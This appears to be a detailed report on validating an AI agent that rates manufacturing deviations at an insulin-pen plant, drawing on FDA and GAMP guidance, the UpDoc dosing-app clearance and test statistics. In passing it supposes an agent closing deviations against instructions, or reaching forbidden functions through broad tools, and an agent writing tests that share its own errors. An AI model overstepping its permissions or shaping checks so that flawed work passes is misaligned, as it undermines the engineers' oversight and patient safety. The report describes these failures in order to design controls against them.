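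Finally, the company records the intended use, the outcome of the risk analysis, what the testers did and found, whether the software is acceptable, and who did the work and when. In the FDA's sample record, which would fit on a page, a manufacturer tests a spreadsheet that graphs nonconformances (failures to meet a requirement). The tester accidentally types text into a field for numbers, and the row immediately shows an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that permits only numbers, repeats the test and declares the spreadsheet acceptable.

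The FDA prefers software-generated logs to screenshots and paper copies. Such logs suit agents well because two runs may reach the same severity class by different routes, one of which may be unsound. A screenshot of the class shows only the result, but a log can also show what the agent searched for, which records it opened and what it did with them.

### Rating the agent's tasks

CSA can cover AI tools, but none of the guidance's four worked examples includes one. The examples are systems for managing nonconformances, staff training, business data and product development projects. A company with an AI agent has to extrapolate from these, and two are similar enough to help.

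In the business data example, a manufacturer connects analysis software to several databases and rates the connections as a high process risk, because faulty data could hide a quality trend and in some cases compromise safety. It rates the reporting functions as not high, on the stated assumption that nobody uses the reports to inform quality decisions. The same reasoning applies to the agent's search of the archive. A precedent that the agent misses should do little harm if engineers at the pen plant keep running their ordinary search. But if they rely on the agent's search alone, a missed precedent could hide that the same lubricant has failed before, so the plant should rate the search as high risk.

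The summary's risk also depends on how engineers use it. While they read the original records before deciding anything, a mistake in the summary is a nuisance they can correct. Once they start basing quality decisions on the summary, the plant can no longer cite the example's lower rating for reports. This shift needs no approval and may leave no trace, because a busy engineer can just stop opening the originals. The plant could watch for the shift by logging whether engineers open the original records.

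The dangerous failure for the severity class is a rating that is too low. The plant would then close the deviation with a short note and release the batch. Pens that deliver too little insulin could reach patients, and some could become seriously ill. If nobody reviews the class, this failure is a high process risk.

An engineer's approval might lower the rating, as the materials checker did, but the checker can compare the material in hand with what the line needs. The engineer judges a proposed class for a past event, often from the same text that the agent read. The plant could defend a rating just below high if the engineer classified the event from the original report before seeing the agent's proposal. If the engineer sees the proposal first and is only asked to approve it, the plant should treat the function as high risk until it has evidence that engineers catch errors this way.

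### When routing includes a decision

The last task, opening corrective actions, seems easy to classify because the FDA lists the routing of corrective and preventive actions among functions that are generally not high risk. A vendor could cite that listing to support light testing for the whole agent.

In a conventional system, though, a person decides what needs doing before routing starts. The software then sends the task to the right engineer and records the due date. If it fails, the task arrives late or goes to the wrong inbox, and the person who asked for it is likely to notice. The deviation agent would decide how serious the event is, what task to open and where to send it. If it wrongly decides that a problem needs no investigation, it opens no task, and no one is expecting one.

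The FDA's nonconformance example supports a stricter reading. One function in that system asks the user whether to correct or recall a product that has already left the manufacturer's control. The function only makes sure that the user considers the question, yet the manufacturer rates it as a high process risk because a necessary recall might never begin if the prompt failed to appear. The manufacturer writes a detailed scripted protocol and repeats the tests in various scenarios to show that the function works reliably. A severity class triggers work much as that prompt does, but the agent would also answer the question it raises. The lower rating for routing therefore fits the agent only if someone else has set the class.

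The same example also shows how to reduce the risk. The functions that open a nonconformance record and assign an owner are not high risk, because the manufacturer has other procedures that separate the affected product, label it and alert line management. The product stays separated even if the software is slow or fails. The pen plant's hold doesn't currently give the same protection, because a low rating from the agent ends the hold even when the rating is wrong. The plant could fix this by holding every affected batch until a person has set the class.

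### The credibility assessment for drug decisions

CSA was written for the device part of the insulin pen. For the drug, FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the seven-step credibility assessment, which the insulin company would need for its counts of low blood sugar in a trial. The draft also covers some uses in manufacturing, because it defines regulatory decision-making to include actions that companies take under the manufacturing rules. It excludes uses for internal efficiency only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. An agent that helps decide whether to hold a batch of insulin is therefore probably within its scope.

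FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page updated in 2026, still calls the guidance a draft, and no final version appears to have followed. According to the page, the draft drew on experience with more than 500 submissions containing AI components between 2016 and 2023.

The first three steps produce a model risk rating for one context of use, meaning the model's exact role and the other evidence the company will consider. The rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, regardless of the model's part in the decision.

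In a manufacturing example from the FDA, a company sells an injectable drug in multidose vials and wants an AI system to inspect images of every vial for the correct fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the company also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so model influence is low and the overall model risk is medium. In a clinical trial example, a model alone decides which participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. Model influence and decision consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.

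In the vial example, sampling is good at detecting a filling line that has drifted, because many vials in the batch will be wrong, but it will usually miss one underfilled vial in a thousand. A rating of low influence therefore fits the first fault better than the second, and a company that uses this reasoning should say which faults its other evidence can detect.

For the deviation agent, the question is how serious an event was. The consequence of a wrong answer is high for every version of the agent, because it depends on the deviation and not on the software. The agent's influence is fairly low when an engineer classifies the event independently and uses the agent's class as a second opinion, and high when the engineer starts from the agent's proposal. The plant would therefore rate the model risk as medium or high. The draft is stricter here than CSA, which would let the plant rate the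 risk of the same task as not high once it had shown that a reliable check would catch a mistake before it affected the patient. The draft's method is also more informative for an agent, because the plant has to write down how much its engineers rely on the output.

In the fourth step, the company plans how it will establish the model's credibility, preferably after discussing the risk rating with the FDA. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for all the information the draft lists on the model's design, data, training and evaluation. The list includes the dataset used to train any pre-trained model the company has built on, which a plant that rents a foundation model usually can't supply. The draft qualifies its list with "as applicable", but such a plant will have to compensate with stronger tests of the finished system.

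If the company concludes in the seventh step that the model is not adequate for the context of use, it can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, assess the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the context of use. For example, if the deviation agent proved unreliable at judging severity, the plant could use it only for summaries. Managers will find that easier to accept if the plan mentions the possibility before testing starts.

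### What GAMP 5 adds

The FDA's CSA guidance refers readers to GAMP 5, an industry guide to computerised systems in regulated work, for additional testing methods. ISPE, one of the professional associations at EMA's workshop, published the second edition in 2022. The guide has no legal force, but medicine makers in the US and Europe use it, so the pen plant can use the same terms with US and EU inspectors.

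GAMP 5 also sorts software by origin. A standard product used as supplied generally needs the least validation work, a product the company configures needs more, and custom code needs the most. This makes sense for conventional software, because many other customers have already used a standard product and reported its faults.

The deviation agent spans these categories. The plant buys the language model, configures the standing instructions and search settings, and writes the code that connects the agent to its quality system. Sorting by origin would direct most of the effort to the connecting code and the least to the model. But the connecting code is ordinary software that engineers can read and test, while a wrong severity class would come from the model. Use by millions of people shows that the model can write fluent text on many subjects, but not that it can rate deviations at an insulin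 plant. For an agent, the plant should set the effort for each part according to its use, and give little credit for the model's popularity.

ISPE published a separate GAMP guide to artificial intelligence in July 2025. It extends the GAMP life cycle to systems that contain AI models, and calls for specifying, testing and monitoring the data and the model as well as the code. The guide gives a company a structure for the work, but the company still has to decide how many errors are acceptable in a given task, as it does under CSA and the FDA's draft.

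### A risk grid for generative AI devices

The insulin company's dosing app needs a different approach, because the CSA guidance does not cover software that is itself a medical device. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported from a conference that month that US and UK regulators were still developing their frameworks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says a formal policy could take months or years, and notes that key guidance came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

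The paper contains ideas for testing a device's competence and a grid for judging risk, which rises along both axes. The horizontal axis shows how independently a function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The vertical axis shows how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

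MedTech Dive reports that a score predicting a patient's chance of a future heart problem is at the low end of the horizontal axis. Two autonomous functions at the high end can carry different risks. For example, wrongly prescribing antibiotics for strep throat may do less harm than wrongly starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells regulatory services to device makers, gives an example close to the dosing app. Advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high even though the software only gives information, and telling the user to consult a doctor does not make the advice less directive.

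Other circumstances can change where a function falls on the grid. The law firm WSGR explains that plain information may carry significant risk if users cannot check it, and that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. The grid does not apply to the deviation agent, which is not a device, but the point about checking does, because even a plain list of related deviations can omit some without the engineer being able to tell.

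Covington considers the grid conceptually similar to the matrix in the FDA's drug draft. Both have one axis for consequences and another for how much stands between the output and the harm. Lenz compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. That comparison is only partly right, because independence affects how many errors get through but not how many the model makes. Suppose a supervised function is wrong in 20% of cases and the supervisor catches nine errors in ten. Errors then reach patients in 2% of cases. An autonomous function that is wrong once in 10,000 cases ranks as riskier on the grid, although it lets through 200 times fewer errors. The grid is a reasonable guide to how much evidence to gather before the error rate is known, but it would be a mistake to use it afterwards in place of the measured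 rate.

For now, the insulin company cannot use the grid to calculate how much testing it needs. Covington notes that the FDA has not said what testing each region requires or how the regions correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. The FDA has also not settled which generative AI functions count as devices.

### Failures that nobody listed

All these methods require a company to think of failures before it can rate them. CSA requires it to identify the foreseeable ones, but an open-ended agent can fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The FDA recognises this difficulty for devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes its discussion paper: "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical. Lenz objects that a company derives its acceptance criteria from its design requirements,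 yet the discussion paper does not discuss how to write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For Lenz, this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk.

The objection is weaker if the plant lists the possible effects of the agent's errors instead of their causes. An agent might under-rate a deviation because of an unusual abbreviation, a misleading precedent, a calm tone in the report or something no engineer would guess. But for some tasks, the list of effects is short. With three severity classes, there are only six ways to give the wrong one, and only three of them are too low. The agent might also return no class. The plant can rate the harm from each of these errors without knowing what would cause the error.

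This works because the output is restricted. A summary, by contrast, can omit or distort any fact in the record, so its possible errors can't be usefully listed. Corrective tasks have the same problem if the agent writes them freely, but much less so if it has to choose from twenty approved templates. A list of effects also doesn't show how likely each one is, which can be estimated only by testing.

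Defenders of the risk-based approach can reply that a plant does not have to foresee a failure to limit the harm. The FDA lets companies do less testing where other controls would reduce the effect of a software failure. Its examples include later inspection, monitoring of all the critical settings in a well-understood process, and verification of every output. A dose-accuracy test on finished pens can catch a batch that delivers too little insulin, whether the fault began with a pump, a seal or an agent that misread a report.

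The reply is sound for faults that such a control can detect, but the lubricant behind the stiff dose buttons might thicken slowly in storage. The pens would then pass every test on the day the plant made them and jam in patients' hands six months later. The plant's main chance of discovering this in time is a full investigation, which a low severity class cancels. Deviation handling is one of the controls that make failures in most of the factory tolerable, but the plant can't also rely on it to make the agent's failures tolerable.

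As a control, engineers could reclassify some of the agent's low-rated deviations from the original reports, without seeing its rationale. If they pick each report with a 10% chance and always recognise a serious deviation, they have a 10% chance of finding an isolated mistake. If the agent makes the same unforeseen mistake on 20 reports, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The plant would learn of a repeated failure even if it hadn't listed it in advance, though possibly after releasing some of the affected batches. This check would probably miss a rare mistake with severe consequences, so to guard against those, the plant would have to review every low rating or leave the classification to its engineers.

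## Designing the agent so that it can be validated

The insulin-pen plant can also reduce the evidence it needs by moving decisions from the agent's language model to ordinary code, where ordinary tests can cover them. UpDoc, an insulin app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, is built this way. The FDA has published two documents about UpDoc, which does much the same job as the dosing app that the pen company has in mind.

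### How UpDoc separates conversation from dosing

Adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin often have to adjust the dose in steps until their blood glucose settles in a target range. UpDoc, a prescription app, guides them through this by voice or text. Its maker, also called UpDoc, described it on 25 June 2026 as the first FDA-cleared software medical device to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

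A healthcare provider first enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the algorithm for adjusting the dose, and what to do about worrying symptoms or readings. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the cloud software as having two parts, a Conversation Service (which the company calls the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The software computes insulin instructions from the provider's settings.

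The FDA does not describe how the two parts exchange data. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the public record and the company's patents that the conversational part turns what the patient says into structured facts. The clinical part would then apply the provider's rules to those facts.

The company's summary, published with the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025), describes some of these rules. By default, no adjustment can change the dose by more than 20%. The dose can rise only once every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the provider. The app records whether a symptom is present and does not try to diagnose it. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The designers therefore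 only had to show that the app stops when a patient reports an unfamiliar symptom, rather than that it handles every such symptom well.

The dosing code should always return the same dose for the same plan and recorded facts, so testers can treat it like the curing formula. The conversational part can word its questions differently every time without affecting the dose, as long as it records the answers correctly.

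Most of the remaining risk lies in that condition. Suppose a patient reports a reading of 60 mg/dL, low enough to need sugar at once, and the app records 160. The dosing code will correctly apply the doctor's rules for 160, and the patient may get a higher dose instead of an instruction to eat something sweet. The 20% limit contains a single error, because a patient on 30 units would go no higher than 36. But if the app made the same mistake before three successive increases, the dose could reach about 52 units (30 × 1.2³), unless it hit the doctor's maximum first. Innolitics likewise says the main question is now whether the model will extract the right facts, rather than whether it will invent a dose. An app can reduce this risk by reading each number back for confirmation. UpDoc can also take readings directly from a glucose meter, so the number never passes through a conversation.

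### What the FDA reviewed

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For UpDoc, that device was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that patients operate by keypad. The FDA received the application, K253281, on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later. It classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator in the device's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry.

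The company tested the software and its cybersecurity, and ran usability studies in which patients and providers carried out the critical tasks. The FDA accepted its evidence of "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios". The company did no clinical testing for the submission.

Neither FDA document mentions artificial intelligence or a language model. Innolitics notes that the public record also omits the model's name, version, prompts and temperature. Innolitics was at first unsure whether the June announcement concerned the same device, but two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, have since linked the two. The FDA may well have examined how accurately the app records what patients say, but no error rate is public.

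The company's announcement also mentions a clinical trial its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, the trial tested a voice-based system for long-acting insulin and ended in December 2022. That was before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models the company was reportedly using by 2024. The trial is therefore better evidence for the general idea of adjusting insulin by voice than for the current product.

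In the same announcement, chief executive Sharif Vakili looked forward to clinicians using agents to "complete tasks autonomously on their behalf". UpDoc already works autonomously in the sense that no doctor has to approve each dose change, but d-Nav also calculated doses for patients at home. In both devices, a fixed algorithm carries out a doctor's plan, so the clearance is no evidence that a language model can judge when a patient needs different treatment. The announcement also describes the platform triggering follow-up tests, which is not among the uses the FDA cleared.

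More independent systems are still in development. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that a US health research agency chose UpDoc in September to build an autonomous agent for heart failure and seek FDA authorisation. Steptoe attributes the 2025 clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions" and expects each later product to give the model a little more of the decision. Each step will need evidence that UpDoc did not have to supply for the 2025 clearance.

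### Taking decisions and permissions away from the model

UpDoc's dosing code is a rule engine, ordinary software that applies fixed rules to structured facts. A rule engine can make a decision only if somebody can write down the rules for it. Insulin adjustment suits this approach because doctors can set it out as a protocol. Severity classification at the pen plant is harder because experienced engineers rely partly on judgement. If the plant writes rules for it, the people who write the rules and those who enter the facts have to use that judgement instead, and either group can be wrong. The plant also has to update the rules whenever the line changes.

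The plant can leave other choices to the model but limit the actions it can take. Suppose the plant instructs the agent never to close a deviation, and the agent obeys in all 300 test runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of doing this. If the agent's account instead has no permission to close deviations, a tester can confirm the restriction by checking the access settings and trying to close one. This works only if the agent's tools are narrow, because an agent that can run any code or operate a web browser may reach the same function by another route. People also have to do whatever the agent can't, and each new permission needs its own assessment.

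Structured outputs limit the agent in a similar way. The agent fills in fixed fields, and ordinary code rejects anything that does not fit. The code can check that each past deviation the agent cites exists, that a quoted sentence appears in that record, and that a proposed task uses an approved template. It can't check whether the cited record is relevant or whether the agent missed a better one. Fixed fields can also force the agent to choose when no option fits, so it needs a way to return "undecided". Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, companies should consider this option when a model's confidence score is very low. A language model's scores are a poor guide to whether its answer is true, so the plant would need another trigger, such as disagreement between repeated runs.

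Finally, the workflow can stop and wait for a named person's approval before any action that the plant cannot undo. An engineer can cancel an unnecessary corrective task, but once the plant lifts the hold on a batch, the pens may be in pharmacies before anyone notices a mistake. The quality system should enforce this stop, because relying on an instruction to the agent would again require statistical evidence that the agent follows it. Stops delay batches and take up engineers' time, and if there are too many, people may start approving actions without checking them. The plant should therefore save them for actions such as lifting a hold or closing a case.

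### Pinning the version and fixing the arithmetic

Pinning means the agent always calls one named version of the model, so the plant keeps running the version it tested. The prompts, tools and thresholds also affect the result, and Innolitics recommends controlling all of them as software. The draft annex would require companies to put a tested model under configuration control and have an effective way to detect unauthorised changes.

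A plant that runs the model on its own servers can detect changes with a checksum, a short number computed from the model's files that will almost certainly differ if the files change. A plant that uses a hosted model can rely only on the vendor's version label. EMA asked the experts at its workshop how manufacturers can keep such changes visible when their suppliers work in the cloud. Pinning the model to one version also means doing without improvements, and it works only until the vendor retires that version.

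A pinned model can still give different answers, because a busy server adds numbers in a different order as traffic changes. Fixing the random seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Arithmetic routines that always add in the same order solve the problem, but they are slower. In tests by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*CoRun*, 2026), generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines and 88.4 with fixed-order ones. At those speeds, a 1,000-token summary would take about 88 seconds instead of 19. Their system, CoRun, fills each batch with dummy entries up to a constant size, so the order no longer depends on traffic. This lets it keep most of the fast routines, and the same step took 32.6 milliseconds.

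On a shared server, one customer's request for deterministic output can slow down everyone else. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then rechecks it under fixed conditions and discards any tokens that do not match. Only the requests that need determinism are rechecked.

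Speed would hardly matter to a plant that handles a few dozen deviations a day. The bigger drawback is that the plant has to run a downloadable model itself unless its vendor offers deterministic output. The plant would then need hardware and specialist staff, and might have to accept a weaker model. Zhao and colleagues also guarantee identical output only with the same model, settings, hardware and software, so moving the same model to a newer type of processor could change the agent's answers.

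### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Deterministic output makes an agent's errors much easier to investigate. Suppose the agent summarises a report of a leaking seal and leaves out an earlier leak on the same pump. An engineer can rerun the case, get the same faulty summary, then change one word of the report and see whether the omission disappears. Any change in the output is due to the changed word. With a nondeterministic agent, the engineer would have to run each version many times to separate the effect of the word from chance.

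But a frozen model repeats its mistakes, so running one test case a hundred times measures accuracy no better than running it once. Determinism also doesn't make the agent consistent across similar reports, because it applies only to identical inputs, and two operators will rarely describe the same leak in the same words.

Determinism can also hide how close a decision was. If the original deviation agent, with sampling switched on, would rate a report "low" 55% of the time and "high" 45%, ten independent runs would have a 99.7% chance of producing both answers, which would warn the tester that the case is borderline. With sampling switched off and the arithmetic fixed, all ten runs would give the same answer. The plant could therefore use sampling to look for borderline cases, but it should take its acceptance results from the settings it will use in production.

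### Recording enough to reconstruct a run

To investigate a mistake, the plant needs to know what information the agent had. A full log includes the original report, the prompt, the model version and settings, each search, the text of every record the search returned, every tool call with its result, and the person's final decision. The log needs the text of each record as well as its number because someone may have edited a past deviation since the run. With the saved text, an engineer can replay the case without searching the current archive.

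In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how often agents repeat both their decisions and their steps, using 2,957 recorded runs on synthetic compliance and data tasks. One setup reached the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order for only 26%. In some compliance cases, the agent used the same tools in the same order and still reached different decisions. A plant that compares only decisions, or only tool sequences, will miss some of these differences.

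UpDoc keeps dated histories of readings, symptoms, insulin instructions and the provider's changes to the plan. Because the dosing rules are fixed, an investigator with these records should be able to recompute a past dose. The company's list of histories does not include recordings or transcripts of what patients said. An investigator would need those to tell whether the app misheard a reading or the patient misreported it.

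Logs take up storage, and the plant has to control who can read them because they may contain personal or confidential information. They also record what the agent did but not the full reason. An engineer can see that the agent opened one record and ignored another, but may still have to run experiments to find out why.

### Using the agent to write ordinary software

Alternatively, the plant could use an AI agent only during development. The agent would write a conventional program, engineers would review and test it, and the plant would freeze and validate the result. No model would run in production. It would not matter if the agent wrote a different program on each attempt, because the plant would validate only the one it kept.

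Severity classification could work this way if operators filled in a short form. Suppose the form asks which of eight parts is affected, at which of four stages the operator found the fault, and which of three ranges the number of pens falls into. It also asks whether the fault could affect the dose or sterility, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". That makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 combinations, few enough for engineers to check the severity class for each one. If someone changes the program later, the plant can rerun all 288 and expect the same results wherever the rules are the same.

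The main danger is that the same agent writes both the program and its tests. If the procedure requires an investigation for "10 or more" pens and the agent reads this as "more than 10", it may put the same error into both, and every test will pass. Engineers should work out the expected results from the procedure themselves. They should also ask for code they can read, because an agent can produce more code than anyone will review.

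A frozen rule program is not a model trained on data, so it should fall outside the draft annex and under the ordinary requirements of Annex 11. But it can handle only the situations that the form describes. It cannot summarise a free-text report or recognise that two differently worded events are related, so the plant may still want a language model for those tasks.

### The redesigned deviation agent

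The redesigned system combines the form and rule program with a more limited agent. An operator who reports 14 pens with stiff dose buttons also fills in the form. Nobody yet knows whether the stiffness affects the dose, so the operator selects "unknown". The rules treat "unknown" as "yes" and classify the deviation as high. They also classify any fault that the form does not list as high, much as UpDoc locks when a patient reports an unlisted symptom. As a result, the plant will investigate some harmless events.

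The agent searches the archive, drafts a summary with links to the original records, and suggests a task from the approved templates. It can read past deviations and create drafts, but has no permission to change a class, lift a hold or close a case. If the free text seems to contradict the form, the agent can flag the case for an engineer to review. A flag can only add scrutiny, so a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, and if the agent misses a contradiction, the case keeps the class that the rules produced. An engineer confirms the class before the plant lifts any hold.

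Because the model no longer proposes the class, this version is much more likely to be acceptable under the draft annex, as long as engineers do not come to rely on the agent's summaries or its ability to spot contradictions.

Ordinary tests can show that the rule program gives the approved class for all 288 combinations, that every record the agent cites exists, and that its account cannot lift a hold. Some claims will still need statistical evidence from a representative set of reports:

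- The agent finds a high enough share of the relevant past deviations, including for rare faults and for each production line.
- Its summaries seldom omit or distort a fact that would change an engineer's decision.
- It usually suggests a suitable template, and returns "undecided" when none fits.
- It catches enough contradictions between the text and the form to justify the false alarms.
- Operators who see the same event fill in the form in the same way, and correctly.

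The claim about operators needs the most attention, even though it involves no AI, because their answers now determine the class. If an operator confidently selects "no" for the stiff buttons, a high deviation could be classified as low even though the rule program processed the answer correctly. Before relying on the form, the plant could have several operators complete it separately for the same past events and compare their answers with what the investigations found.

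## Testing a system whose outputs vary

The insulin-pen plant needs statistical tests to support several claims about its redesigned deviation agent, such as that the agent finds most of the relevant past deviations. The plant also wants to know whether the agent could safely propose severity classes, because US rules allow that use and the final Annex 22 might too.

Two drafts describe how a company could run such tests. Sections 4 to 9 of the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 cover acceptance criteria, test data, test execution, explanations and confidence scores. Companies may also apply these principles to language models in non-critical uses. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers the statistics in more detail. It is written for AI in medical devices, such as the company's dosing app, and doesn't apply to a factory tool, but the same statistical methods do.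 The FDA published this draft in January 2025 and has not finalised it. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October.

### Describing the inputs and measuring the current process

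Under the PIC/S draft, an expert in the process must describe the data the model will receive, including rare variations, before acceptance testing starts. For the deviation agent, that means reports from every line and shift, about both the drug and the device part of the pen. It also means two-word reports, reports that describe two faults, and reports full of one technician's private abbreviations. Since the plant can't list every future report, it can list the ways past reports have differed and check that the test set covers them.

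The plant then divides the reports into subgroups, for example by line, equipment, type of fault and severity, because a good average can hide a bad subgroup. Suppose the agent handles 529 of 540 reports from the filling lines correctly, but only 41 of 60 from labelling. It is right 95% of the time overall but 68% of the time on labelling. The draft annex would require enough cases in every subgroup to calculate the results with adequate confidence. The FDA's device draft is more lenient and calls for that many cases only where a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, with "reasonable numbers" elsewhere.

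The draft annex requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the plant must first measure how accurately its engineers rate deviations. It can't treat the archived ratings as correct, because staff close low-severity deviations with a short note, and any serious events they under-rated are among the cases nobody investigated. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 closed deviations, 50 rated high and 950 rated lower. A panel re-rates a random 200 of the 950 and concludes that four should have been high, which suggests about 19 missed events among the 950. The engineers would then have caught only 50 of about 69 serious deviations, or 72%, even if all their high ratings were right.

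A plant with that record could introduce an agent that misses 28% of serious deviations and still satisfy the clause. So the plant should also set an absolute minimum detection rate, based on the harm a missed deviation could do. The FDA's device draft recommends testing the system and its comparator on the same cases, so that neither gets easier ones.

The panel's ratings also serve as the reference answers for the test. Three engineers could rate each report independently, without seeing the original class or the agent's proposal, and a fourth could settle disagreements. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the uncertainty in such a reference, including how much experts disagree. If the panel is wrong on 3% of reports, a perfect agent would score about 97%, and the plant could not use that panel to show 99% accuracy.

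Published tests have this problem too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers wrong, making the agents look overconfident.

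### How many cases are enough

To test for ratings that are too low, the plant can measure sensitivity, the share of truly high-severity reports that the agent rates high. An agent with sensitivity *p* has a *pⁿ* chance of rating all *n* independent high-severity reports high. The plant can choose *n* so that an agent with only the minimum acceptable sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. For a minimum of 95%, that takes 59 reports, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. If the agent rates all 59 high, the plant can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

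The number of test cases needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. The table is based on the assumptions that the plant receives 30 reports a day and that 5% of them are high severity.

| Sensitivity supported | High-severity cases needed, with no misses | Total reports to collect | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 | about 6 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 | about 6½ months |
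| 99.9% | 2,995 | 59,900 | about 5½ years |

A large test set can still contain few high-severity reports. Of 600 ordinary reports, only about 30 would be high severity. If the agent catches all 30, the plant can claim a sensitivity of only about 90%, because an agent at that level would catch all 30 nearly 5% of the time. The other 570 reports help to measure false alarms but not missed deviations. The plant can add high-severity reports from its archive, once the panel has checked them. It then has to weight the results when calculating overall accuracy, because the test set no longer has the same mix of reports as daily work.

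The FDA's device draft is slightly stricter than this arithmetic. It describes basing acceptance on the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on that side. The plant would then need 72 cases for 95% sensitivity and 368 for 99%. The FDA does not generally accept a main result that ignores this uncertainty, so a plant that requires 95% sensitivity can't pass the agent just because it caught 57 of 60 cases (95%).

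Tests that allow no misses also reject many good agents. An agent with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 cases. If the plant instead tests 181 cases and allows up to four misses, it can make the same 95% claim, and the 99% agent has about a 96% chance of passing. The plant has to choose the plan before testing. If it starts with the 59-case plan and switches after one miss to a plan that allows one miss in 93, an agent with 95% sensitivity would pass about 7.5% of the time overall instead of 5%.

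All these figures assume independent cases. The agent will probably get twenty reports about the same bad batch of lubricant all right or all wrong, so the plant should count them as a single case or account for the correlation in its analysis. No realistic test before release would reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 reports.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Because the agent's answers vary, the plant should run each case several times. The FDA's device draft distinguishes repeatability (agreement between measurements under the same conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under different conditions chosen in advance). To check repeatability, the plant could repeatedly submit the same report to the same version of the agent with the same copy of the archive. To check reproducibility, it could have several operators write up the same event, or run the agent at busy and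 quiet times of day.

The wording of instructions deserves particular attention in testing. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction, and separately made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Most models performed well despite the tool failures and format changes, but sensitivity to rewording varied substantially between models.

Repeats are tempting as a cheap way to enlarge the test. If the plant runs 300 reports ten times each, it has 3,000 results, but the ten results for one report tend to agree. Statisticians measure this with the within-report correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if repeats of one report agree no more than runs of different reports, and 1 if they always agree. The results are then worth as much as this number of independent runs:

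total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per report − 1) × ρ)

If the results of repeated runs on the same report have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 545 independent runs (3,000 ÷ 5.5). If the agent is right 90% of the time overall, this correlation means that an agent that gets a report wrong once has a 55% chance of getting it wrong on the next run, compared with 10% for a new report.

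A plant that ignored the correlation would report a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points around the 90%, when the true margin is about 2.5. Running 545 different reports once each would give the same 2.5-point margin. Repeating the original 300 reports more times would hardly help, since even unlimited repeats would estimate accuracy no more precisely than 600 independent runs. The FDA's draft likewise warns that ignoring the correlation between repeated measurements on one patient can produce intervals that are too narrow.

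*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The plant can find out how well the agent will handle the next 300 reports only by testing it on different reports.

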